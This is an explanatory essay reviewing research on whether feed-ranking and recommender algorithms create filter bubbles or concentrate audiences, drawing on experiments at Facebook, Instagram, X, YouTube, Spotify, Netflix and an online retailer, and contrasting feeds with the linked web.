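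Nyhan and colleagues avoided the sampling problem by using Facebook's software to estimate the politics of every adult user in the United States in 2020. The median user got 50.4% of posts from sources with the same political leaning and 14.7% from sources with the opposite one. About a fifth of users got more than three-quarters of their posts from like-minded sources, and slightly more than a fifth got less than a quarter of their posts from them.

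These figures classify content by who posted it, so a cousin's holiday photos count as like-minded content if the cousin votes the same way. News made up only 6.7% of the median user's feed, and explicitly political content 6.9%.

People differed more in the news links they saw. Liberals and conservatives often saw different political stories, according to CSMaP's *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), a summary by one of the centres that ran the research. The difference was greater for stories from pages and groups than for stories from friends. It could come from ranking or from the pages people had chosen to follow, so separating the two causes required an experiment.

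### The 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram

Meta let academics change what consenting users saw during the 2020 US presidential election. Under the agreement, the academics had the final say over the papers and Meta couldn't block results.

In one experiment, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, replaced some people's ranked feeds with chronological ones for three months. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023). CSMaP gives these changes:

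| Content | Average share of the feed | Change with a chronological feed |
|---|---|---|
| Political, Facebook | 13.5% | up 15.2% |
| Political, Instagram | 5.3% | up 4.8% |
| From untrustworthy sources, Facebook | 2.6% | up 68.8% |
| From untrustworthy sources, Instagram | 1.3% | up 22.1% |
| Uncivil, Facebook | 3.2% | down 43% |
| Uncivil, Instagram | 1.6% | no decrease |

On Facebook, people with chronological feeds also saw more from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. Ranking had been showing them less of this material, which fits Pariser's account. But they also saw more from untrustworthy sources once ranking was removed, perhaps because some of those sources post very often and so take up more of a chronological feed.

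People with the chronological feed also spent about a fifth less time on Facebook than those who kept the ranked feed. They spent 37% more time on it than the average American user, while those with the ranked feed spent 73% more.

None of this detectably changed how polarised people were or how much they knew about politics. Guess and colleagues wrote that their findings "rule out even modest effects", as quoted in Reason's *Our News Feeds Ourselves* (2023).

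Nyhan and colleagues tested the filter-bubble hypothesis more directly. They randomly assigned some of 23,377 Facebook users to see fewer posts from friends, groups and pages that shared their politics. The experiment ran from September 24 to December 23, 2020, and participants didn't know which group they were in.

| Source of posts | Unchanged feed | Feed with fewer like-minded posts |
|---|---|---|
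| Same political leaning | 53.7% | 36.2% |
| Opposite leaning | 20.7% | 27.9% |
| Neither | 25.6% | 35.9% |

People in the second group typically saw 92 like-minded posts a day instead of 143. Politically neutral sources filled more of the freed space than opposing sources did, probably because most people follow few accounts they disagree with. People in the group were also more likely to respond to each like-minded post they still saw, so a recommender trained on those responses would have tended to show them more such posts again.

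Nyhan and colleagues found no significant effect on any of eight measures of political attitudes. They could confidently rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, roughly enough to move someone from the middle of the population past another 5% of people. For seven of the eight measures, the estimate was 0.03 standard deviations or less. They also looked for effects in particular groups, such as people with strong views or very one-sided feeds, and found none in 272 tests.

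A third experiment removed posts that friends had reshared, which cut political news in the feed by more than half. The reshared posts included a lot of unreliable material, but even more that was reliable. The narrower feed left people knowing less about the news, but not measurably more polarised.

### The emergency changes

Meta changed its usual ranking during these experiments. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that the company made 63 emergency changes around the election to reduce misinformation about voter fraud. They found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% between November 3, 2020 and March 8, 2021. Guess and colleagues hadn't mentioned the changes, so readers could easily have concluded that Facebook's usual ranking was good at filtering out such sources.

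The criticism weakens the finding about untrustworthy sources but probably doesn't reverse it. In the experiment, these sources made up about 2.6% of the ranked feed and 4.4% of the chronological one. If the emergency changes had cut the ranked feed's share by 24% throughout, it would have been 3.4% without them, and the chronological feed's share would still have been about 28% higher. The real correction should be smaller, because the first 40 of the experiment's 91 days came before the changes. But Bagchi and colleagues think a surge of false claims about the election may have hidden part of the drop. The changes would have had to cut the share by about 41% to account for the whole difference.

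Guess and colleagues replied that their main conclusions stood. They said the original paper had acknowledged that its results applied only to the ranking in use at the time. Meta said it had been open about the changes. According to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*, the project's independent observer, Michael Wagner, said Facebook had announced the changes publicly but the researchers hadn't discussed them much.

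The argument then widened to whether Meta had too much control. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* objects that none of the original papers explicitly mentioned the emergency changes, and that the academics relied on Meta's classifications. In *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*, González-Bailón and Lazer (2025) strongly reject the charge that they let Meta control how they coded their data. The academics controlled the analysis, but Nyhan and colleagues' figures for like-minded posts depend on how accurately Facebook's software predicted people's politics.

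The emergency changes matter less for the null results on attitudes in Nyhan and colleagues' experiment, because both groups had ranked feeds and so presumably got the same changes. But the changes may have made everyone's feed calmer than usual, and the experiment can't show what would have happened without them.

Another paper from the project, *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026), reports an experiment that cut people's exposure to sources that repeatedly published misinformation by about 70%. The cut had no measurable effect on a long list of outcomes. A misinformation researcher writing in UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) worries that platforms will use the paper to clear themselves of blame. Exposure to these sources was low on average but highly concentrated, so finding no effect for most users doesn't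 establish that the heaviest readers were unaffected.

### Switching ranking on and off at X

The Meta experiments removed ranked feeds for people who had used them for years. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) also studied what happens when people start using one. X let its users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one, so the researchers didn't need the company's help.

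The polling company YouGov recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month. Before the experiment, 76% used the ranked feed, which was the default, and 24% used the chronological one. In July 2023, Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it. The average participant spent seven weeks in the study, and 4,965 completed the final survey. About 85% said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

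Some participants also installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in both of their feeds. The researchers could therefore compare what the same person would have seen with and without ranking:

| Type of account | Share of posts, chronological | Share of posts, ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 42.4% | 51.6% |
| News outlets | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| Political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
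| Official accounts | 4.8% | 5.1% |
| Other | 4.5% | 4.7% |

Ranking cut posts from news outlets by more than half and replaced them with posts from entertainment accounts and activists. Across these five types, the Herfindahl index of concentration rises from 0.30 to 0.36, so the ranked feed was narrower by this crude measure. But the index combines everyone's posts and counts all entertainment accounts as one type. A ranked feed brings in accounts the user doesn't follow, so it could contain more individual accounts than the chronological feed while covering fewer types.

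On X, conservative posts made up a larger share of the political posts that users saw in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. For Democrats, the share rose from 5.4% to 9.3%, so ranking showed them more views they disagreed with. For Republicans and independents, it rose from 52.4% to 54.2%. However, ranking promoted activists on the user's own side more strongly than those on the other side.

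The survey results depended on which feed people had started with:

| Result after the experiment | Stayed chronological | Switched to ranked | Stayed ranked | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of top policy priorities that match Republicans' | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Think investigations of Donald Trump are unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Don't have a positive view of Ukraine's president | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
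| Follow any conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

People who switched ranking on moved towards conservative positions by 0.12 standard deviations on an index combining all the questions about policy and current events. A shift that large would rarely occur by chance (p = 0.004). People who switched ranking off didn't move back. A small sample can't explain this, since about three times as many people had started on the ranked feed as on the chronological one.

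Gauthier and colleagues' explanation is that ranking changed whom people followed. People who switched it on were more likely to start following conservative activists. To isolate this effect, the researchers compared people's chronological feeds, which are not ranked, at the end of the experiment. The feeds of people who had spent the seven weeks with ranking contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of those who had never switched. Someone who turns ranking off still follows these accounts, so the software's earlier suggestions continue to shape a feed that seems to be the user's own choice.

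Neither switch affected which party people identified with or their affective polarisation, meaning how much more warmly they felt towards their own party than the other. The shifts in opinion came mainly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views barely changed.

The main weakness is that people who started with the chronological feed had chosen it, and they were slightly older, better educated and more interested in news. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for these differences and got similar results, but the two groups may have differed in ways nobody measured, such as how much they liked to be in control. Perhaps people who choose a chronological feed are more sensitive to ranking. The explanation based on follows is plausible, but only 2,387 people shared their accounts and 599 ran the extension at the end.

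The shift's direction may also be specific to X in 2023. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi argues that X's software promoted whatever got the most responses, which at the time happened to be conservative content. The same kind of ranking could favour the left on another platform or in another country.

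The experiment is strong evidence that a ranked feed can change people's opinions, but it doesn't support Pariser's account of how. In a filter bubble, each person sees more of what they already believe, but X's feed showed everyone more conservative posts, whatever their politics.

### YouTube and TikTok

People worried more that YouTube's recommendations would lead viewers to ever more extreme videos than that viewers would miss opposing views. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi et al., 2024) tested this with bots that simulated users. Each bot first copied a real person's viewing history. Some bots then kept watching what that person had watched, while others followed YouTube's recommendations.

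On average, the bots that relied on recommendations watched less partisan material than the real people did. The difference was largest for the heaviest viewers of partisan videos. When a bot switched to moderate videos, the recommendations beside each video stopped reflecting the bot's partisan history after about 30 videos, though the home page changed more slowly. Because YouTube had changed its recommender in 2019, these results don't show whether earlier fears were justified.

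Bots can show what a site recommends, but not whether the recommendations change people's opinions. Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, had people use a YouTube-like site. Participants watched up to five videos, choosing each next one from four suggestions. In the slanted version, three of the four suggestions mostly agreed with the video they had just watched, while in the balanced version two agreed and two disagreed.

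The slanted recommendations had only limited effects on people's policy views. The test was brief, and both sets of suggestions included videos from both sides, so participants could watch only one side or find the other if they were curious. That is realistic, but it means the experiment didn't test what happens when opposing videos disappear.

Other studies with bots have looked for a political slant across a whole platform. *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States* used 360 bots, divided equally between six political groups from far left to far right, and reached the conclusion in its title. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* found a skew towards Republican videos. It also calculated what the bots would have seen if TikTok had picked videos only by their likes, shares and other responses, to check whether popularity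 explained the skew. These opposite findings are another reason not to generalise from the direction of the effect on X.

### A model in which a little ranking helps

Wang and Chang (2026), in *Modest Algorithmic Mediation can Maximize Topical Diversity in Hybrid Human-AI Systems*, suggest that ranking can both widen and narrow what people see, depending on how much of it there is. In their model, the topics a user sees are a mixture:

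topics seen = ρ × the user's estimated preferences + (1 − ρ) × topics from followed accounts

Here ρ is the strength of ranking, from 0 for none to 1 for a feed based only on estimated preferences. Suppose the accounts someone follows post mostly about health and never about farming, but the software has worked out that this person likes farming:

| Feed | Health | Education | Farming | Herfindahl index |
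|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed accounts only (ρ = 0) | 70% | 30% | 0% | 0.58 |
| Equal mixture (ρ = 0.5) | 45% | 15% | 40% | 0.39 |
| Preferences only (ρ = 1) | 20% | 0% | 80% | 0.68 |

A feed that mixes what friends share with what software recommends is more varied than either source alone, because each includes things the other would leave out. With too much ranking, the feed narrows to the person's existing interests.

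In simulations based on real posts, Wang and Chang measured variety on a scale from 0 to 1. It rose from 0.57 without ranking to a peak of 0.61 when the amount of ranking, ρ, was 0.12. It returned to 0.57 at about ρ = 0.35 and fell to 0.36 with ranking alone, a loss about five times as large as the gain at the peak.

One study compared its model of feed ranking with data on 18,076 Twitter users who retweeted members of Congress between 2014 and 2018. The average variety of topics rose from the equivalent of 2.3 equally common topics in 2014 to 3.7 in 2017, the year after Twitter introduced ranking, and then stopped rising. Differences between users shrank until 2017 and grew again in 2018. According to the model, ranking supplied about half of what people saw by then, close to the share at which it would start to reduce variety.

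This is weak evidence about Twitter. The average user made 13 of these retweets in 2014 and 43 in 2018, and someone who retweets more can cover more topics. Wang and Chang also acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of ranking from those of the 2016 presidential election. For most years, they adjusted two settings in the model to match two numbers from the data, so a reasonably good fit is unsurprising.

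The model's main conclusion doesn't rely on those data. Whether ranking narrows a feed depends on how narrow the user's follows already are, because mixing two different sets of topics usually gives more variety than the narrower set alone. Someone who follows only cycling accounts has more variety to gain from a recommender than someone who follows a hundred accounts on different subjects.

### Why the results differ

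The Meta and X experiments conflict less than they appear to. Guess and colleagues switched ranking off on Facebook and Instagram and found no effect on political attitudes. Gauthier and colleagues found the same when they switched it off on X. Switching ranking on did have an effect there, but nobody has tested that on Facebook, where almost everyone had already used a ranked feed for years. Earlier ranking may therefore have influenced which friends, groups and pages people followed, and so what they saw in the chronological feed, although Nyhan and colleagues found no difference between newer and longer-standing Facebook users in a separate experiment.

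X's algorithm also had more political posts to choose from. Politics made up almost half of the posts in X's chronological feed, compared with about one in seven on Facebook during the 2020 experiment. The ranked feed on X also showed people posts from strangers, whom they could then follow, whereas Facebook's feed in 2020 drew mostly on accounts they already knew.

The studies also measured different things. Opinions about a recent investigation are easier to change than loyalty to a party, which many people have held since their youth. The Meta studies did ask about issues and candidates as well as party feeling, so this explains only part of the difference. Affective polarisation can change too. Gauthier and colleagues cite another experiment on X in which moving hostile political posts up or down people's feeds changed how they felt about the other party. That experiment targeted a particular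 kind of hostility, while switching to a chronological feed changes many things at once, and some of those changes may cancel out.

Milli and colleagues found that ranking made Twitter users feel worse about the other political side, but they asked people immediately after each tweet. Such feelings may fade within hours, which would explain why surveys weeks later found no effect. They could also build up over years, but no experiment has lasted long enough to find out.

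The experiments on Facebook, Instagram and X changed the feeds of only a small fraction of users. Milli and colleagues point out that ranking may also affect what people write. If a newspaper learns that angry headlines do well in ranked feeds, it will write more of them, and people with chronological feeds will see them too. An experiment comparing the two kinds of feed would then find little difference, even if ranking had made both angrier.

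## Do recommenders concentrate the whole audience on fewer things?

One person's range can widen while everyone's choices converge. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carmen each read one article, and all three articles are different. Each article gets a third of the group's reading, so the group's Herfindahl index is 3 × (1/3)² = 0.33. A recommender then gives all three people the same two articles:

| | Before | After |
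|---|---|---|
| Ana reads | A | A and B |
| Ben reads | B | A and B |
| Carmen reads | C | A and B |
| Index for each person | 1 | 0.50 |
| Index for the group | 0.33 | 0.50 |

Each person now sees more, and could fairly say that the recommender broadened their reading. But the group's index has risen to 0.50, and nobody reads article C anymore. If the change ran the other way, each person's range would narrow while the group's widened.

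We can't tell from studies of individual feeds which of these is happening. Most of the evidence about whole audiences comes from shops and streaming services, some of which have published the results of experiments on their customers.

### An online shop

In August 2013, one of the five largest retailers in North America tested recommendations on its Canadian website for two weeks. Lee and Hosanagar (2017), in *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*, analysed what 1.1 million visitors viewed and bought. Most visitors saw no recommendations. The retailer showed two smaller, randomly chosen groups a panel on each product page, usually with six products. One group saw products that people who viewed the product had also viewed, and the other saw products that people who bought it had also bought. Both methods are forms of collaborative filtering.

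Total sales became more concentrated in both groups. The shop divided its catalogue into hundreds of subcategories, such as speakers or desktop computers. Without recommendations, the best-selling subcategory accounted for 2.2% of purchases and the top five for 10.0%. With the panel based on purchases, those shares rose to 5.6% and 14.5%. Concentration rose in 15 of the shop's 16 departments, and the rise was statistically significant in seven of them. Lee and Hosanagar got similar results when they compared groups of equal size. They needed this check because a small group of customers buys fewer different products than a large one, which can make its purchases look more concentrated.

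This experiment is weaker evidence on whether recommendations widen individual choice, though other researchers sometimes cite it to show that they do. Most buyers bought only one thing in the two weeks, so there was little variety to measure. With about 960 subcategories, someone who buys one product scores roughly 0.999 on the Gini scale that Lee and Hosanagar used, and someone who buys two products from different subcategories scores 0.998. The groups' averages barely differed, and the direction of the difference varied by department.

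Films were the clearest case. Individual buyers bought from more genres when they saw recommendations, while total film sales became more concentrated. With the panel based on purchases, comedy was the top genre, and its share of sales was 11 percentage points higher than that of action, the top genre without recommendations. Lee and Hosanagar attribute this to recommendations leading similar people to explore the same products.

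Obscure products sold more copies, but sales of popular products rose by a larger amount. As an invented example, if a small manufacturer's sales rise from 100 to 105 while the shop's total rises from 10,000 to 11,000, the manufacturer's share falls from 1% to 0.95%.

### Podcasts on Spotify

An experiment on Spotify found almost the reverse. In *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020), Holtz, Carterette and colleagues studied 852,937 subscribers in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on Spotify. For two weeks in spring 2019, the app showed them all a row of ten podcasts near the top of its home page. For about half, a neural network picked the podcasts based on the music they listened to. The others saw the ten most popular podcasts among people of their age group, gender and country.

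| Measure | Effect of personalised recommendations |
|---|---|
| Podcast streams per user | up 28.9% |
| Variety of categories per listener | down 11.5% |
| Differences between listeners | up 6.0% |
| Gini coefficient of the 1,000 most played podcasts | down from 0.692 to 0.642 |

With personalised recommendations, each podcast listener kept to fewer categories, such as comedy or true crime, but listeners differed more from each other and less popular podcasts got a larger share of plays. Total listening also rose, entirely because of people who wouldn't otherwise have tried a podcast.

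The figure for individual variety covers only people who played something. Among everyone in the experiment, average variety rose by 21%, because people who played nothing count as having zero variety, so starting to listen raises the average. Whether recommendations narrowed people's listening therefore depends partly on whether going from no podcasts to one kind of podcast counts as narrowing. Holtz and colleagues also estimated that variety fell by 11.3% among people who would have listened either way, so new listeners alone don't explain the drop.

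Holtz and colleagues suggest that their results differ from Lee and Hosanagar's because the two experiments used different algorithms, settings and measures of diversity. The difference between the control groups probably matters at least as much. In Lee and Hosanagar's experiment, shoppers without recommendations searched and browsed for themselves. On Spotify, the control group saw a bestseller list, which pushes everyone in the same demographic group towards the same ten podcasts. Collaborative filtering could easily concentrate audiences more than browsing does, while personal recommendations concentrate them less than a bestseller list does.

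Neither control group closely resembles readers of the linked web. A hobbyist's links page gave readers one person's choices instead of a chart, and those choices differed from one hobbyist to another. The shop's control group is the closer comparison because it at least found things without a recommender.

### Music on Spotify

In *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020) analysed about 70 billion plays by over 100 million users in July 2019. They represented each song as a list of 40 numbers, based on which songs people put in the same playlists, and measured how far each person's songs were from that person's average. By this measure, a funk song and a Gregorian chant are more varied than two Beatles songs, while a simple count would treat both pairs as equally varied.

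Almost everyone chose more varied music for themselves than Spotify chose for them. People whose listening had become more varied since July 2018 had also tended to shift from Spotify-programmed playlists and radio stations towards their own collections.

This doesn't show that recommendations narrow people's taste. A radio station that starts from one song is supposed to play similar songs, and people may use it when they want that and explore on their own at other times. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. Their category of programmed listening also includes charts and playlists compiled by human editors, so it doesn't measure only what software does.

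Among equally active users, those with the most varied listening were up to 25 percentage points less likely to leave Spotify within a year than those with the least varied. If variety makes people stay, a recommender that only tries to pick the next song a listener will like could cause Spotify to lose subscribers. But the link may exist only because people who love music listen widely and also keep paying for it.

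### Netflix without its recommender

Netflix can't easily switch off personalisation for millions of customers, so Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, modelled what people watch and simulated the change. They used 35 days of viewing by about two million Americans with access to roughly 7,000 films and series. The model separates how much a person would want a title anyway from the boost it gets by appearing on their home page. Netflix then ran an experiment that made some kinds of title more prominent and others less, and the model predicted the resulting shifts in viewing fairly well, with a correlation of 0.86.

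These are the simulated effects of replacing the current recommender:

| Replacement | Engagement | Herfindahl index | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% | −0.7% |
| The most popular titles for everyone | −12% | +42.5% | −0.1% |
| Matrix factorisation | −4% | +37.5% | +1.1% |

Engagement here means the chance that someone watches anything on a given day. Matrix factorisation is an older form of collaborative filtering, which Netflix described using about ten years earlier.

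The most surprising result, in the first row, is that Netflix's recommender concentrates viewing only slightly more than picking titles at random would, and gets people to watch considerably more. A bestseller list concentrates viewing much more than the recommender does and gets people to watch much less, which fits the result for podcasts.

The two measures of concentration also give different results. When every home page shows the most popular titles, the Herfindahl index rises sharply while the Gini coefficient hardly changes. The Herfindahl index gives most weight to the biggest hits, whereas the Gini coefficient reflects inequality across all 7,000 titles, most of which have small audiences under any system. Someone who reported only the Gini coefficient could conclude that a bestseller list does no harm to diversity.

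These figures warrant some caution. Five of the six researchers worked for Netflix and hold a financial stake in it, and the sixth was a paid contractor. They simulated a basic, untuned version of matrix factorisation, so the 37.5% rise may be unfair to the system Netflix actually used. They also didn't simulate Netflix without recommendations, and the results don't show how varied each person's viewing is.

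### Why popular things get recommended

Popularity bias is a recommender's tendency to favour items that already have a large audience, beyond what people's tastes would justify. In *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*, Fleder and Hosanagar (2009) trace it to collaborative filtering's reliance on past sales and ratings. The method can't recommend a product with very few of either, even if buyers would love it.

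Suppose a shop has to choose a lamp to show to people who are looking at a tent:

| | Bestselling lamp | Little-known lamp |
|---|---|---|
| Total buyers | 2,000 | 4 |
| Buyers who also bought the tent | 200 | 3 |
| Share who also bought the tent | 10% | 75% |

The bestselling lamp wins by 200 to 3 if the shop counts buyers. The little-known lamp wins if the shop compares percentages, but its percentage is based on only four people, and a cautious engineer would probably exclude any product with so few sales. Either way, the bestselling lamp gets the space, and next month's data will make it look even stronger.

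Recommenders make this worse when they learn from behaviour that they caused. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2018), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated several such systems and found that users became more alike without getting more of what they wanted. If two people have similar records, the software shows both of them the same film, and when both watch it their records become more similar. This makes the software more likely to show them the same thing next time, even though they may have watched the film only because neither was shown anything else.

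The third mechanism is social influence, which can concentrate an audience without a recommender. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes a website where 14,341 people could download songs they had never heard. Only some of them could see what earlier participants had chosen. Stronger social influence made the songs' success more unequal and harder to predict, though the best songs rarely did badly.

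In a later experiment with 12,207 people, Salganik and Watts reversed the popularity figures so that unpopular songs appeared to be hits (*Leading the Herd Astray*, 2008). For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the reversal didn't hold for the market as a whole.

Feeds display likes and views, so they expose people to this kind of influence all day. But bestseller lists did the same long before feeds, and so did blogrolls. Social influence probably explains much of why audiences gather on a few hits. It explains less about what has changed since the linked web, unless feeds have made it stronger.

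### The diversity paradox

Some researchers use the term "diversity paradox" for cases where each person's choices become more varied while the audience as a whole concentrates on fewer things. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* that much of the paradox comes from looking at a single moment instead of following people over time.

One study used records of 1,021 Amazon shoppers and 366 users of Last.fm, a music service, to simulate two years of choices with eight different recommenders. Each simulated person took a fixed share of their choices, anywhere from none to all, from the recommender's list and made the rest alone. The recommenders retrained every month on the simulated choices.

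At the end of the two years, the paradox was visible on Amazon. People who relied more on recommendations generally spread their purchases a little more evenly, while total purchases became more concentrated. With one recommender, the collective Gini coefficient was 0.71 when nobody followed recommendations and 0.95 when everybody always did. In one illustration, raising reliance from 20% to 80% increased coffee purchases by 36%, while some less popular products lost most of their sales. On Last.fm, individual listening became much more even, but the concentration of total listening changed little.

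Barlacchi and colleagues instead followed the same simulated people from month to month and found that individual diversity fell steadily in both datasets, however much people relied on recommendations. They conclude that the feedback loop gradually narrows everyone's choices, and that the apparent widening is an illusion.

That conclusion goes further than the simulation supports. The simulation included people who ignored the recommender, so if diversity fell at every level of reliance, it fell for them too. Something other than the recommender must therefore cause at least part of the decline. One possible cause is the rule for independent choices, which drew 40% of each person's options from things they had already bought often.

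Another is their measure, an individual Gini coefficient that covers only items the person has already bought. It therefore tracks how evenly people spread their purchases and doesn't directly account for how many different things they buy. Someone who has bought coffee once and batteries once scores 0, which counts as perfectly diverse. If that person later has ten purchases of coffee and one each of nine other products, the score rises to 0.43, which counts as less diverse even though they now buy ten kinds of product instead of two.

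Three of the eight recommenders more than doubled the overlap between Amazon shoppers' purchases when people relied on them completely. On Last.fm, the largest increase in overlap was about 15%. The method that helped obscure artists most there was one of the oldest, and it belongs to the same family as the one that concentrated sales in Lee and Hosanagar's shop. So newer recommenders don't necessarily spread attention more widely, despite the Netflix result, and the same method can have different effects on groceries and music.

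### Do unknown creators have a better chance?

In *The Long Tail*, Chris Anderson predicted that recommenders would mainly move people from hits to niches. The evidence is less encouraging for the most obscure work. At Netflix, targeting titles to the right viewers helped moderately popular titles most. The biggest hits are already widely known, and Zielnicki and colleagues suggest that the smallest titles may be too specialised to target well. Less popular podcasts gained from recommendations on Spotify, but only compared with a bestseller list.

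These services choose from catalogues of finished products, and most of the films and series on Netflix had a professional budget, whereas TikTok also carries first videos from newcomers. On the linked web, a new page had to wait for somebody with readers to link to it. A feed that includes posts from accounts its users don't follow can show a newcomer's first video to a few hundred people straight away and use their responses to decide whether to show it to more. X deliberately does something similar for small accounts.

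Unknown creators therefore probably find a first audience more easily than they did with links, but they may find it harder to keep. X's recommender drops posts after a couple of days, while a good page about bicycle wheels could keep collecting links for ten years. A viewer who enjoys a stranger's video also has little reason to remember who made it, because the feed will show them another enjoyable video whether or not they follow anybody.

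None of the experiments above compares the two systems. Platforms could help by publishing the share of viewing time that goes to accounts less than a year old, and how many of those accounts still have an audience a year later. The equivalent for the linked web would be the share of visits in 2004 that went to new blogs. Researchers might still be able to estimate this share from old traffic records, at least for the larger blogs.

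### Has culture become more alike?

Kyle Chayka, a staff writer at The New Yorker, argues in the book *Filterworld* (2024) that recommenders have flattened culture. Chayka says that people who make things learn what does well in feeds and copy it, until music, clothes and even coffee shop interiors look or sound much the same everywhere.

If that is right, a recommender should make different people's choices more alike. The evidence is mixed. Choices became more alike in the Canadian shop and in the simulations of Amazon, but hardly at all in the simulations of Last.fm. On Spotify, listeners given personalised podcast recommendations were less alike than listeners given a bestseller list.

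But Chayka's claim is mainly about the work itself, so even a clear answer about audiences wouldn't settle it. Suppose a hundred coffee shops all had white tiles, hanging plants and the same wooden stools. If each had 1% of the customers, the Herfindahl index would be 0.01, the lowest possible for a hundred shops, yet a visitor would still feel that they were all the same. The shop, podcast and Netflix studies measured how people divided their attention among the things on offer, so they couldn't have detected those things becoming more alike.

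Creators adapt their work to the ranking, as they have on X, but this makes work more alike only where the ranking rewards everyone for the same thing. X uses mostly the same weights for all posts, which could push writers towards the same tricks for getting replies. But its predictions of how people will respond differ from reader to reader, so a post about canal boats can do well by pleasing only people who like canal boats. Holtz and colleagues point out that producers may do best with many cheap niche programmes or with a few expensive ones for everybody, depending on how varied audiences are. A plausible guess is that feeds make form, such as a video's length or its first three seconds, more uniform while leaving subjects at least as varied as before.

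Researchers could test this with music, because recordings survive from before and after feeds spread. They could take a random sample of songs released each year since 1995, measure features such as length, tempo and how soon the chorus arrives, and calculate how much the songs from each year differ from one another. Spotify's lists of 40 numbers wouldn't work, because they reflect which songs people put together in playlists, not how the songs sound. If Chayka is right, songs should become more alike as feeds spread, especially in genres whose listeners rely on recommendations. A general decline in variety that began well before feeds would point to some other cause, such as record companies copying each other's hits or musicians using the same software.

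## What did links do that feeds do not?

Much of what people say they miss about the linked web is being able to tell who wrote something, why it was connected to something else, or how to find it again a year later. Measures of variety and concentration don't capture this, because they count what people saw or bought.

### Derakhshan, Dash and Caulfield

Hossein Derakhshan started a Persian-language blog in 2001 and became known as Iran's "blogfather". The blog at one point had 20,000 visitors a day, according to Nieman Storyboard's interview with him, *5(ish) Questions* (2017). He said in the interview that Iran had charged him mostly over his posts. He was in prison from November 2008 until November 2014. Global Voices' *After 6 Years in Jail* (2015) describes "The Web We Have to Save", the essay he published in July 2015 about how the internet had changed while he was in prison.

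Newport's *The Six Year Transformation* quotes Derakhshan calling the hyperlink his "currency". A blogger who linked to someone sent them readers, which gave them some influence. In Maiello's interview *Why the Web Is Dying*, Derakhshan said that he kept a huge list of other blogs, and that many Iranians came to start their daily surfing there. He also said that authors used links to talk to each other, by quoting a post, linking to it and answering it on their own sites, while readers talked to authors in the comments.

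In a passage from *The Web We Have to Save* quoted by Downes, Hossein Derakhshan wrote that after his release from prison he found social networks treating a link as just another object, like a photo. People now got what he called the Stream, a flow of posts that software picked for them. He thought it made the internet resemble television, which he described as "linear, passive, programmed and inward-looking".

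The comparison with television describes TikTok well, since the next video arrives whether or not the viewer has asked for anything. It was less accurate for the Facebook of 2015, which mostly showed posts from accounts people had chosen. Unlike television viewers, people using these platforms can also reply and make their own posts or videos. Blogs, like platforms, list posts in a fixed order. The blog post *Hyperlinks and saving the web* (2016) agreed with Derakhshan about links but not about the Stream.

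In his talk *The Garden and the Stream* (Caulfield, 2015), Mike Caulfield, who worked on online education, contrasted two ways of using the web. In a garden, people keep revising pages and the links between them, and visitors find their own way around. In a stream, posts appear in order of time, and each one makes sense only if you know what it is replying to. Caulfield called blogging "the prototypical Stream". On this view, the blogging whose loss Derakhshan regretted was an earlier stream, and gardens were already in trouble before Facebook.

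Anil Dash, a blogger and technology entrepreneur, was more concerned with control. *The Web We Lost* (Dash, 2012) listed things people could once do or expect, including having a site at their own address, taking a full copy of their data to a competitor, and looking up who had linked to them. Technorati let people do the last by collecting links from hundreds of thousands of blogs, though Dash admitted it was awfully slow.

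### Credit and evidence

Ingram (2015) recalled in *Facebook, Twitter and the death of the link* that bloggers used links to show they had done their research and to show respect for other writers. Readers who doubted a claim could click the link to check it.

Feeds also give credit. When a post is shared within a platform, the credit may be more reliable than it was on blogs, because a repost carries the author's name automatically, while a blogger had to remember to add a link. The credit tends to disappear when the material comes from elsewhere or when an account copies a post instead of sharing it.

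To find out whether readers notice whose work they are reading, researchers tracked the desktop browsing of British volunteers in March and April 2017, and questioned them 10 to 48 hours after they had opened a news story. The Reuters Institute's *I saw the News on Facebook* reports the results, from 1,609 people and 3,128 completed surveys:

| How they reached the story | Named the right outlet | Named it, if it was their main news source |
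|---|---|---|
| From another page on the outlet's site | 81% | 92% |
| From Facebook or Twitter | 47% | 80% |
| From a search engine | 37% | 72% |

People who reached news stories through social media were more likely to remember the platform (67%) than the outlet. *News Brand Attribution in Distributed Environments*, the journal version of the study, found that people who went directly to an outlet were more likely to remember it, even after controlling for age, sex and media habits.

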